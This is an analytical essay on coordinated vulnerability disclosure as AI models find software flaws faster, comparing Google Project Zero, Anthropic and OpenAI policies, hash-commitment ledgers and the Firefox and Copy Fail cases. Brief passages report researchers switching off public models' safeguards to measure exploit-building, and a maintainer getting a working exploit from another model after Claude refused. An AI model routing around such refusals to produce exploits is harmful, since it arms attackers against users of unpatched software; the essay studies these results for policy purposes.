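The kind of code seems to explain much of the gap between the two results. All six Mythos-linked flaws are in C, a language common in operating systems. In tests by Simecek and colleagues, the median model found 31% of the C flaws in four scans, compared with 81% of the JavaScript flaws. GPT-5.5 found two of the six Mythos-linked flaws (33%) in at least one of its three attempts. The two rates for C are similar, though six flaws are too few for a precise comparison.

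Neither experiment gives a daily rate of discovery. Calculating one would require knowing how often attackers scan the relevant code and how well they choose which files to examine, and both experiments skipped the choice of files. An attacker who scans the right files once a week would need about nine weeks on average if each scan had an 11% chance of success, or about ten days if it had a 68% chance. The experiments could also overstate success, because the flaws were already public and the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

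An average would also hide large differences between flaws. When the models in the AISLE experiment also received a short briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt, but never found four of the others when they were the target. A single waiting period is therefore too long for some flaws and possibly too short for others. A finder could test how easy its flaw is to find by giving the code to a few cheap public models. If they report the flaw on the first scan, the finder can't safely assume that attackers don't have it. If they miss it, that is only weak evidence that attackers have missed it too, since an attacker may use a better model or run more scans.

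Searching a large program from scratch costs more than checking the right files. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and wrote patches for them. Each flaw would let somebody with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. It used OpenAI's specialised security model, which most attackers presumably can't get, but the price would not deter a government or a successful criminal group.

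Rediscovery also happens in practice. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to deal with two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used to run many websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. If two friendly teams can find the same flaw, a hostile one may have found it too. But OpenAI chose to publicise this case, so it doesn't show how common rediscovery is.

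The Linux kernel's maintainers have gone furthest in acting on the rediscovery of bugs. Under their new reporting guide for Linux 7.4, bugs found with AI go through the public process without an embargo, according to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). The reason, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), is that AI finds the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

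### Whether a deadline speeds up the fix

The best-known statistical evidence on the effect of publication comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and three colleagues, 2010). Using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, it estimated that a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public.

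Taken at face value, that would shorten an average wait of 30 days to about 12. In the one-attacker formula, 12 days of public exposure is better than 25 days of secret exposure to a fast attacker, but much worse than the day or two of exposure to a slow one. The data are also old. Even if the effect is that large, it would not be enough in the example with 100 attackers.

A deadline could get much of this benefit with less risk to users, because an unfixed flaw becomes public only if the owner misses the deadline. Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws under its 90-day deadline from February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period, to July 2025. Owners fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix.

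Four-fifths of the fixes that missed the 90-day deadline arrived within the following two weeks, which suggests that owners schedule their work to meet the deadlines. Fixes come more slowly under the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day limit, which fits this explanation. The comparison is rough because the two programmes report different flaws to different owners, but it would be odd if owners needed more time mainly when they had been promised more.

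Project Zero adds that one software maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. There is no comparison group to show what these companies would have done without a deadline. Some owners also put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports without one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving lower priority to other flaws, including more dangerous ones, which the rate of on-time fixes doesn't measure.

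A deadline works only if the owner believes the finder will enforce it. By its own count, Project Zero had extended only ten of 2,103 deadlines. In the longest case, it published Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, 216 days after the report. Anthropic has been less strict. In November 2026 it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without public disclosure, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. A maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without disclosure might not take the next one very seriously.

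There is a good reason for leniency, though. Many of Anthropic's reports go to open-source projects, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company had confirmed patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had identified in such projects. A deadline can push a large company to reassign engineers, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to write patches.

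Suppose a small project can fix five flaws a month and receives 50 reports on the same day. With a 30-day deadline, 45 flaws would become public without a fix. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a manageable pace with the maintainers before it sends a large number of reports. If it sends five a month, the project can meet every deadline, but the last five reports arrive nine months late. At the slow attacker's rate, each of those flaws has a 40% chance of being found by the attacker before the maintainer hears of it. The official disclosure window starts with the report, so it doesn't include the time users were already in danger.

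The length of a deadline also depends on how much harm results if the owner misses it. Project Zero has long held that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers. Each report usually describes only one of the several flaws an attacker needs for a complete attack, and turning it into a working attack takes skilled labour. Attackers with those skills could find other flaws anyway, and the fix normally arrives soon after the deadline.

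This argument has become weaker. In announcing the new policy, Silvanovich says that language models have made attackers faster at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, a published report is now more useful to an attacker who previously couldn't have turned it into a working exploit. Faster rediscovery favours a shorter window because it makes secrecy less valuable, but faster exploitation makes a missed deadline more dangerous, which favours a window that owners can meet.

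### What the three companies promise

Google's new schedule for Project Zero applies a single rule to nearly every flaw. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets Anthropic's terms for flaws the company finds in other people's software, and *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets OpenAI's.

| Question | Google's Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
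| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When does it publish? | 90 days after the report, with or without a fix; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | For reports from 1 January 2027, after 30 days for critical and high severity and 45 for the rest, or once a patch is out, if sooner; earlier reports keep 90 days | No fixed date; usually once the owner agrees |
| Does severity matter? | No | Yes | No fixed rule |
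| Is there a further wait after a patch? | No | About 30 days before full technical details | None specified |
| What if attackers are already using the flaw? | Seven-day deadline | Seven days, with up to seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix | It may publish |
| Can the owner get more time? | Only in rare cases, such as some hardware flaws | 14 days on request if a fix is progressing, and longer in exceptional cases | Yes, timelines are open-ended |
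| What if the owner doesn't reply? | It publishes on the normal date | It aims to contact a coordinator after 15 days, and publishes at the deadline | It may publish |

Project Zero simplified its rules partly because of the volume of reports. Silvanovich says the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. Under the old policy, the publication date depended on whether a flaw counted as fixed, and staff often had to exchange several messages with an owner to agree on that. The team still intends to track fixes, but the date no longer depends on them, so both sides can automate the process. The team can publish early if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, somebody else has made the details public, or the owner asks it to.

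Anthropic has left itself more room for judgement. It will negotiate the timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is slow to update, and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. It also aims to give every maintainer time and support if the same flawed pattern affects many projects. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that checks open-source projects with Anthropic's models.

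OpenAI also expected AI to find many more flaws, but it reached almost the opposite conclusion. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default, because OpenAI expected its models to find increasingly complex bugs, which might take more collaboration and time to fix. Google and Anthropic shortened their windows more than a year later.

OpenAI's disclosure timeline is open-ended, but its policy allows it to publish without the owner's consent if, for example, there is credible evidence of exploitation, the owner can't be reached or has not acted diligently, or OpenAI considers disclosure essential to protect the public. A serious disagreement over severity may also justify publication. OpenAI can share the information with bodies such as CISA instead of publishing it.

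These exceptions cover most situations in which a deadline would matter. But the owner can't tell in advance when the finder will lose patience, so it has less reason to hurry than if the first message had set a date. The approach works best with owners who would have acted promptly anyway. It also gives a struggling volunteer project the time it needs, which a fixed deadline may not.

OpenAI's plan from October 2026 is for critical flaws in software that many products share. It grew out of the work on PHP, and Zorz describes five stages:

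1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, or a security company might write rules to block attacks.
3. Governments join the response. For PHP, these included CISA and other US offices as well as international partners.
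4. Once the fix and the publication plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, those involved publish guidance and help people install it.

The maintainers make the final decision on who hears early. They consider how far an organisation can protect others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Some participants might receive only signs of an attack to look for, while others receive working exploit code.

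Early notice shortens the time that users remain unprotected after the patch, a period the formula ignores. It also increases the chance of a leak. If 50 organisations know about a flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking it during the month, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Project Zero generally avoids sharing its reports this way because of that risk. Early notice makes more sense for PHP than for most software, because a few large hosting and security companies can protect many websites at once.

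OpenAI's plan does not settle how long the whole process should take. The timetable would change if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, a public patch revealed it, or slow repairs increased the risk. OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long disclosure windows should be.

### Severity and the wait after a patch

Google and Anthropic both think 90 days is too long for the most serious flaws. They disagree about whether less serious flaws should get more time. Silvanovich argues that severity is a poor basis for a publication date because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

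The formula partly supports her. If one flaw does twice as much harm per day as another, secret and public exposure both become twice as harmful, so the choice between waiting and publishing stays the same. Her premise is more doubtful, because attackers have limited time and may search hardest where a serious flaw is most likely. The premise becomes more plausible as attackers use AI to scan everything.

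Severity matters more when an owner can't fix every flaw at once. Anthropic's rule gives critical flaws 30 days and others 45, so the owner knows which to fix first, and users are better off if the owner follows that order. That makes the rule useful even if Google is right about secrecy. The two policies also differ because Google's Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity, so it has less need for a lower grade.

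One drawback of basing the deadline on severity is that the finder and the maintainer can disagree about how severe a flaw is. A deadline that ignores severity avoids this dispute. Anthropic says it will generally accept the maintainer's assessment, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high would gain 15 days. Most maintainers probably wouldn't abuse this, but an overworked one would be tempted to.

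The second disagreement is about whether to wait after a patch comes out before publishing the details. Google used to wait 30 days so that users could install the patch. Silvanovich now considers that wait pointless, because attackers can use language models to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. She calls zero time between patch and exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of what attackers do. On this view, withholding the details creates a false sense of secrecy and leaves defenders knowing less than attackers.

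Anthropic has shortened its own wait from 45 days to 30. It still waits so that downstream users have time to install the fix. It can publish sooner if the details are already public or if publishing them would help stop an attack, and later if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

Google's argument seems especially strong for open-source software, where anyone can read the changed lines of code, and much of Anthropic's work is on such software. Even before Project Zero changed its policy, it regarded a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure. But an open-source component may be part of hundreds of products, and the maker of each has to release an update. If even some attackers can't reconstruct the flaw from the patch, withholding a working exploit gives those makers more time. Which company is right depends on how many attackers can't do this, and neither company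 gave figures when it announced its policy.

Until 2028, Google's Project Zero will often wait longer than Anthropic to publish after an early patch, although Google no longer thinks the wait protects anyone. Suppose a maintainer fixes a critical flaw 20 days after the report. Under its new terms, Anthropic would normally publish full details on day 50. Project Zero would publish on day 90 under its present rule, day 60 under its 2027 rule and day 30 under its 2028 rule. If the fix instead arrived on day 29, the 2028 rule would give users only one day before publication, while Anthropic would wait until day 59.

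### The owners' objections

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the software makers to which it reports the most vulnerabilities. They worried mainly that an immediate change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the makers were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, so the team is shortening the wait in two steps, from 90 days to 60 and then to 30.

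The makers also warned that some companies might decide they could never meet a very short deadline and stop trying. Google's answer is again the gradual schedule, which it calls "challenging but realistic". That is sensible for large companies, which can hire people and automate their testing in a little over a year, but less convincing for small open-source projects, which Google probably did not consult.

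The makers' other objection was that owners would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more severe ones reported by others. Project Zero's own experience suggests that they are right to expect this. Google hopes that owners will eventually be able to fix every reported flaw quickly, but that doesn't really solve the problem in the meantime. Other finders could remove Project Zero's advantage by setting 30-day deadlines too, but an owner with more reports than it can handle would then have to choose which flaws to leave unfixed when they become public.

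## What can be published before a fix exists

However short the deadline, the finder knows about the flaw for some time before anyone fixes it. The finder may still have good reasons to write about it during that time. An AI company might want to show what its model can do, and firms that depend on the software might want warning that an update is coming. The finder can publish some of what it knows and keep the rest secret, but attackers may be able to work out the rest, and AI models have made that easier.

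### From a bare announcement to working code

Suppose a company's model finds a flaw in Lantern, a fictional image viewer, and the company privately sends Lantern's maintainers a full report. The table shows who else benefits as the company publishes more.

| What the company publishes | Who benefits | What attackers learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That its model finds serious flaws | The company gets attention, and defenders get a general reason to prepare | Almost nothing |
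| How many it has found | Software owners and governments can estimate how much repair work is coming | Very little |
| That one is in Lantern | Firms that build on Lantern can get ready to ship an update, and Lantern's competitors may win customers | Where to search |
| That it is a memory error triggered by a picture file | Users can judge the danger and avoid pictures from strangers | What to search for |
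| Which part of the code contains it | Skilled users can switch that part off | Most of what a search would have told them |
| A picture that crashes Lantern | Security firms can test their defences | A starting point for an attack |

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in "every major operating system and every major web browser". This gives attackers little help, because it covers so many products and they already assume that large programs have flaws. Google Project Zero (2019) thinks that naming a single product usually gives them little help too, citing a flaw in Android's media server as an example. But readers can't check such a general announcement, which is one reason critics call these posts marketing.

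Details that seem harmless separately can identify a product together. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published on the same day, described an unfixed flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of program that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart. The post did not name the program, but it said that the program was in real use, that its programming language protects against most memory errors, and that the flaw let one customer's machine write to memory outside its own. Only a handful of programs fit that description, so an attacker had few to search.

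A proof of concept reveals the most. Google Project Zero defends publishing its own partly by arguing that this helps administrators see which patches are urgent and lets experts check their defences. But it normally publishes this code after a fix or a missed deadline. The benefit is smaller before a fix, because administrators have no patch to install.

### Project Zero's early notices

Project Zero began posting early notices on 29 July 2025, under a trial policy called Reporting Transparency. Each notice appears within about a week of the report and gives the product, its owner and the dates, but not the kind of flaw. Big Sleep, Project Zero's joint project with Google DeepMind, adopted the same policy.

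Willis, who announced the trial, wanted to shorten what he calls the "upstream patch gap". When a chip maker fixes a driver, for example, phone makers still have to add the fix to their own updates, and users stay exposed until they install one. A phone maker that sees its chip supplier on the list can ask about the flaw and set aside time for the update. The public can also see how long the whole process takes.

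The list gives little evidence so far that this works. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) listed 57 of that year's reports as closed. For each, it tries to record when the first known user's device received the fix. It had a date for only 11, always the same day as the fix. The date was unknown for the other 46, including every flaw in the phone chips and drivers that the trial was mainly about.

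Willis accepted that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to owners with no downstream firms to warn, but said such owners received a minority of the team's reports. That argument had become weaker by November, when 33 of the 44 reports still within their deadline were to Apple, which mostly ships its software directly to its own customers.

On his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier liked the extra pressure the trial put on owners to patch quickly, but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

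The list partly answers the second objection, because it shows that Google is willing to publish its own missed deadlines. Six flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of them were in Google's Android and Pixel products. But Google still chooses which products to search, and a reader who sees Apple's name 33 times may not realise that this partly reflects where Project Zero has been looking.

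Naming a product also reveals more about some flaws than others. The list includes both Windows, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and libhevc, a much smaller video decoding library whose code anyone can read. Willis promised to withhold anything that would "materially assist discovery", which is easier to believe for Windows than for libhevc.

### Anthropic's sealed findings

Anthropic withholds the product's name and publishes a fingerprint of the finding instead. The process has five steps:

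1. A Claude model reads a project's code, tests its suspicions on a running copy that is cut off from the internet, and writes a report. Another run of the model filters out trivial findings.
2. An outside security firm tries to reproduce the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic skips this step for some findings, including when maintainers ask for unchecked ones.
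3. Anthropic or the firm sends the report privately to the maintainers.
4. Anthropic publishes a hash commitment, which is a fingerprint of the secret text. This can happen before the report goes out.
5. After the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the text, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of the potential vulnerabilities in their April post because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. For others, the team published 15 hashes with labels such as "Lock screen bypass on smart phone", and promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

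In May, Anthropic moved to a public dashboard with a ledger that lists one hash for each finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry shows only the hash and a date until the maintainers have received the report. It then also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name and the kind of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes.

Anthropic publishes a vulnerability's severity but not the product it affects, and Project Zero does the opposite. Anthropic's approach gives attackers less information and avoids a panic over any particular program. But downstream firms can't use the published entries to prepare, because they can't tell which ones affect them.

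### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. For the ledger, Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 128 characters. The fingerprint of "abc" begins b751850b, and the fingerprint of an empty text begins a69f73cc. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its fingerprint, or to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

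Suppose the company from the earlier example hashes the sentence "Lantern has a minor flaw" and publishes the hash on 1 March. On 1 June, after the fix, it publishes the sentence itself, and anyone can hash it and compare the two hashes to check that the wording is the original. If the company had changed "minor" to "critical" in the meantime, the hashes would not match.

This hash would hide the sentence poorly because the sentence is easy to guess. An attacker could combine the names of 680 projects with four levels of severity to get 2,720 possible sentences, then use a laptop to hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches.

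The remedy is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the string along with the text. If the string has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. An attacker who tried a billion a second would need around 10^22 years to try them all with a single guessed sentence.

Guessing a file's contents can also help honest readers. Carlini and colleagues warned in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". They used SHA-3-224, which gives every empty file a hash beginning 6b4e0342. None of the 15 hashes begins that way, so the files are not empty, though they could still contain nonsense.

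Anthropic's ledger entries don't appear to include a random string. The sealed text of *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* (2026), a revealed entry about the website software Craft CMS, has no field for one, and several other fields are blank, including the location of the flaw. But an attacker would have to guess the identifier, the time to the second, and two paragraphs of technical prose exactly, so I think the text was well hidden in practice. A random string would still be an easy precaution for entries with shorter descriptions.

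### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that the text existed when the hash became public and hasn't been altered since, but not that it existed any earlier. Anthropic (2026) takes the commitment dates on the dashboard from its own records, and warns that they may be earlier than when it computed or listed the hashes. A sceptical reader therefore needs an independent copy of the page, for example from a web archive.

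The hash in the Craft CMS entry is no evidence that Anthropic found the flaw first. Anthropic dates both its report and the patch to 18 February 2026, the hash to 8 May, and the reveal to 20 May. The dashboard did not launch until 22 May, so the public apparently never saw the hash while the text was secret. By then the patch had been out for three months, and anyone could have read it and written the same description. The maintainers' records would be much better evidence.

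A hash also does not force anyone to reveal the text. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has checked the ledger several times since its launch. In June, he counted ten findings that were still sealed after the 90-day deadline (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*).

A sealed finding may not be valid. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries by September, more than the 202 that the ledger showed as fixed. Not all of these were false alarms, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that the flaw was already known. It never removes the hashes of withdrawn entries. Without that safeguard, a company could seal thousands of guesses and keep only those that turned out to be right.

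The hash also doesn't show that the owner knows about the flaw. Garrity found 191 entries that Anthropic did not seem to have reported yet. The hash can't show that a finding is new either, and 18 of the revealed flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

Severity is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude's ratings exactly matched those of the outside firms for 88% of 1,868 findings. But Garrity reports that, among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the difference to maintainers often applying project-specific rules that Claude can't see.

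The agreement with the firms may also look better than it is. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and confirmed that severity for only 62%. In the November comparison, the equivalent figure is 96%. Claude may have improved, but the comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones when deciding what to report. Many findings that reviewers downgraded may never have entered the ledger.

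### The dashboard's figures

Anthropic's headline number is easy to misread because "disclosed" on its dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public. The Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) pointed out this meaning in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, when the dashboard launched. The table gives the figures for 2 November 2026.

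| Stage | Number | What Anthropic counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Those the firms judged real, including duplicates and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects |
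| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which the maintainers have responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainers have since released a fix |
| Identifiers | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub; one flaw can have both |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Nobody outside the process can fix those flaws, and their disclosure windows have not begun.

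Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, or 1.7% of the candidates. The lower figure is not a fair success rate, because nobody has checked most of the candidates. The 12% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the update that introduced the dashboard, gave three reasons for the low number of patches at that time: many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers had too much to do. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

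These reasons have different implications. Recent reports only need more time, and unannounced fixes mean users are safer than the percentage suggests. Overloaded maintainers are a real problem, which more reports would make worse. False alarms also lower the percentage, but they don't put users in danger.

The totals are not completely stable either. In September, Garrity could not reconcile the 421 patches on the dashboard with the 202 fixed entries in the ledger. Between October and November, the number of reported flaws fell because Anthropic found that many duplicated its own earlier findings.

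A better measure would follow the reports from a single month and count how many had a fix after 90 days. The published totals allow only a rough estimate. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, all of those reports were more than five months old, and the total number of patches had reached 629. Even if all 629 were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have a known fix. Removing duplicates and counting unannounced fixes would raise this figure, but the share is probably well below the 85% of Project Zero's reports that owners fix within 90 days.

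The backlog is also growing. Between the two dates, Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day, while the number of reports, after Anthropic removed duplicates, rose by about 21 a day.

### Whether a hint gives the flaw away

Partial notice is safe only if attackers can't easily find the flaw from what the finder has published. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) argues that they now can. He helps maintain cohttp, a library for web servers, and in August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw in it.

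Before studying the proposed fix, he gave AI agents the affected code and told them roughly what type of problem to look for. Claude refused because of its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent produced a working attack on his own test server in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly for others to review. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw.

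The requests arrived after the fix was public, so they are at most evidence that attackers watch for patches. They may even have been a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly try common attacks on websites and this was a common type of flaw. Counting similar requests on the preceding days would help rule that out.

Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents is better evidence about hints, but he already knew which library and which code to examine. Someone told only that "a web library" had a flaw would have had much more code to search. His experience is a good reason not to publish the type of flaw together with the name of a small project. It is weak evidence about the risk of announcing the number of flaws, or of naming a product as large as Windows.

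Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues on 15 known vulnerabilities. An agent using GPT-4, now long obsolete, exploited 87% of them with the public description and 7% without it. Public descriptions are usually more detailed than a rumour, so the experiment probably overstates the value of a hint. A newer model would also find more flaws without help, so withholding the description would make less difference. Hints are most dangerous for flaws that models can find only with help.

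There are better measurements of what models can do with more detailed information. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos's results on two academic tests. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mythos did when given recent patches for Firefox and Windows. In the table, an exploit is a working attack, which is harder to build than an input that only crashes the program.

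| What Mythos received | Flaws | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description and an input that triggers the flaw | 898 in various programs | 157 exploits within two hours |
| The patch and a vulnerable version | 41 in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21 exploits |
| The patch and both versions | 18 in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 14 crashes, 8 exploits |
| Both versions, without the source code, and Microsoft's advisory | 21 in the Windows kernel | 18 crashes, 8 exploits |

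Mythos produced its first Firefox crash in 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour. Its first Windows crash took 31 minutes. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, which many criminals could afford. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, crashed 11 of the 18 Firefox targets and 15 of the 21 Windows ones, but built only two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. Xiao and colleagues had turned off the safeguards that would normally make the public models refuse.

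These times somewhat overstate the models' speed. Each is the fastest of three attempts, and the Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defences. Mythos was also given patches already identified as security fixes, whereas a real attacker may have to pick the important change out of hundreds. That may not be much of an obstacle, though, because when Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws, it chose 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them. Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own model and supported the development of the two academic ones, so the evidence is not independent of the company. The designers of the Chrome test did verify its results.

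With open-source software, attackers can read a fix before users can install it. The Firefox patches were visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Mythos had its first exploit 18 days before users could get the corresponding update. A company that publishes its blog post as soon as the corrected code appears may therefore be publishing too early, although waiting for the release would not protect users from attackers who read the code.

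None of these tests covers the most common partial notice, which names the product and perhaps the type of flaw. The cheap models in AISLE's test found many flaws when given only the files that contained them, so naming the faulty file can be close to full disclosure. Nobody seems to have tested less detailed notices by giving the same model the same code, first with only the product's name and then with the type of flaw as well.

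A vague notice can also expose flaws that nobody has reported. Madhavapeddy's agents found several besides the one in the report. In the test with 898 flaws, Mythos broke into another 69 targets through a flaw other than the one described. If a company names a small project, attackers may search it thoroughly and find a flaw that the maintainers don't know about.

Before publishing a draft, a company could test it by giving the product's code to an open-weight model on its own computers, first without the draft and then with it. If the model finds the flaw only when it has the draft, the company should remove details until the model can no longer find it. A draft that passes this test may still help an attacker who has a better model, but failing would be a good reason to wait for the fix.

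## Recent disclosures compared

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote on its website about a batch of Firefox flaws before Mozilla had fixed all of them. The following month, the security firm Theori disclosed a Linux flaw four weeks after the kernel's developers had fixed it. Theori's post caused a public dispute, mainly because the organisations that deliver Linux to most users had received no warning, so the post came too early for most of the people it affected.

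### Firefox

Anthropic found the Firefox flaws while building a harder test for its models. In late 2025, its Opus 4.5 model nearly solved every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. The researchers collected past Firefox vulnerabilities and asked a newer model, Opus 4.6, to find them in old versions of the browser. It found a high percentage of them, but its training data may have included the answers, so the researchers then gave it the current version, where any flaw it found would be new.

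According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Claude reported a memory error in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, within twenty minutes. Three researchers confirmed the error. The team then filed a report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, with a description and a patch that Claude had written. By that time, Claude had found another fifty inputs that crashed the browser.

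While the team was sorting through these crashes, a Mozilla researcher got in touch. Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk, even those that might not be security issues. Anthropic sent 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in 2025. If each vulnerability came from a single report, about four in five reports described something else. A small project might have struggled with that ratio, but Mozilla had agreed to receive such reports. Its engineers said they trusted the reports because each came with a short test case, a detailed proof of concept and a suggested patch.

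Anthropic published its account on 6 March. Firefox 148 had fixed most of the reported issues by then, and Mozilla planned to fix the rest in later releases. Anthropic doesn't say whether the remaining issues included any of the 22 vulnerabilities. The post gives mostly totals and describes the first flaw only by its type and the part of the browser it affects. A companion post explains how Claude built an exploit for one of the flaws.

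Mozilla had notice, since the reports went into its own tracker. Anthropic says only that Claude found the 22 vulnerabilities over two weeks and gives no date for the first report, so the length of that notice is harder to establish.

The main benefit is that fixes reached hundreds of millions of users. Ben Asher and colleagues report no attacks. They also tested how dangerous the flaws were by having Claude try to exploit them several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000. Claude exploited two of the flaws, but only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal defences. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment. The advantage was brief, because Anthropic's later Mythos model was much better at building Firefox exploits.

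### Copy Fail

Copy Fail is a Linux kernel flaw, dating from 2017, that lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine gain root access, or full control of it. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, suspected that the kernel's cryptography code handled some data unsafely. He gave the idea to Xint Code, Theori's AI tool for finding flaws, and it found Copy Fail in about an hour.

Theori published the flaw on the Xint blog. The post, Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, gives these dates:

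- 23 March: Theori reports the flaw to the Linux kernel security team.
- 24 March: The team acknowledges the report.
- 25 March: Developers propose and review patches.
- 1 April: The fix enters the main version of the kernel.
- 22 April: The flaw receives a CVE ID.
- 29 April: Theori publishes the details and a working exploit.

The kernel team therefore had 37 days' notice and needed only nine. Google's Project Zero would have published at about the same time, on 1 May, because its rule then set publication 30 days after the fix.

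Theori's timeline lists no notice to Linux distributions, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which package the kernel with other software and send updates to their users. Brian Pak of Theori later wrote that the firm had given the kernel security team a working exploit, and had since learned that such details do not automatically go downstream. Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, quotes Pak's statement in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), on the public oss-security mailing list.

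This mattered because distributions often keep an older version of the kernel for years and copy selected fixes into it. James (2026) pointed out in *CVE-2026-31431*, on the evening of publication, that the affected kernels before version 6.18 had no fix. Three of the four distributions on which Theori demonstrated its exploit used version 6.12 or 6.17, and the fourth used an early release of 6.18 from before the fix. Theori advised users to update their distribution's kernel package, but the distributions had no patches ready. It also suggested switching off the vulnerable part of the kernel, but this did not work on some common business versions of Linux.

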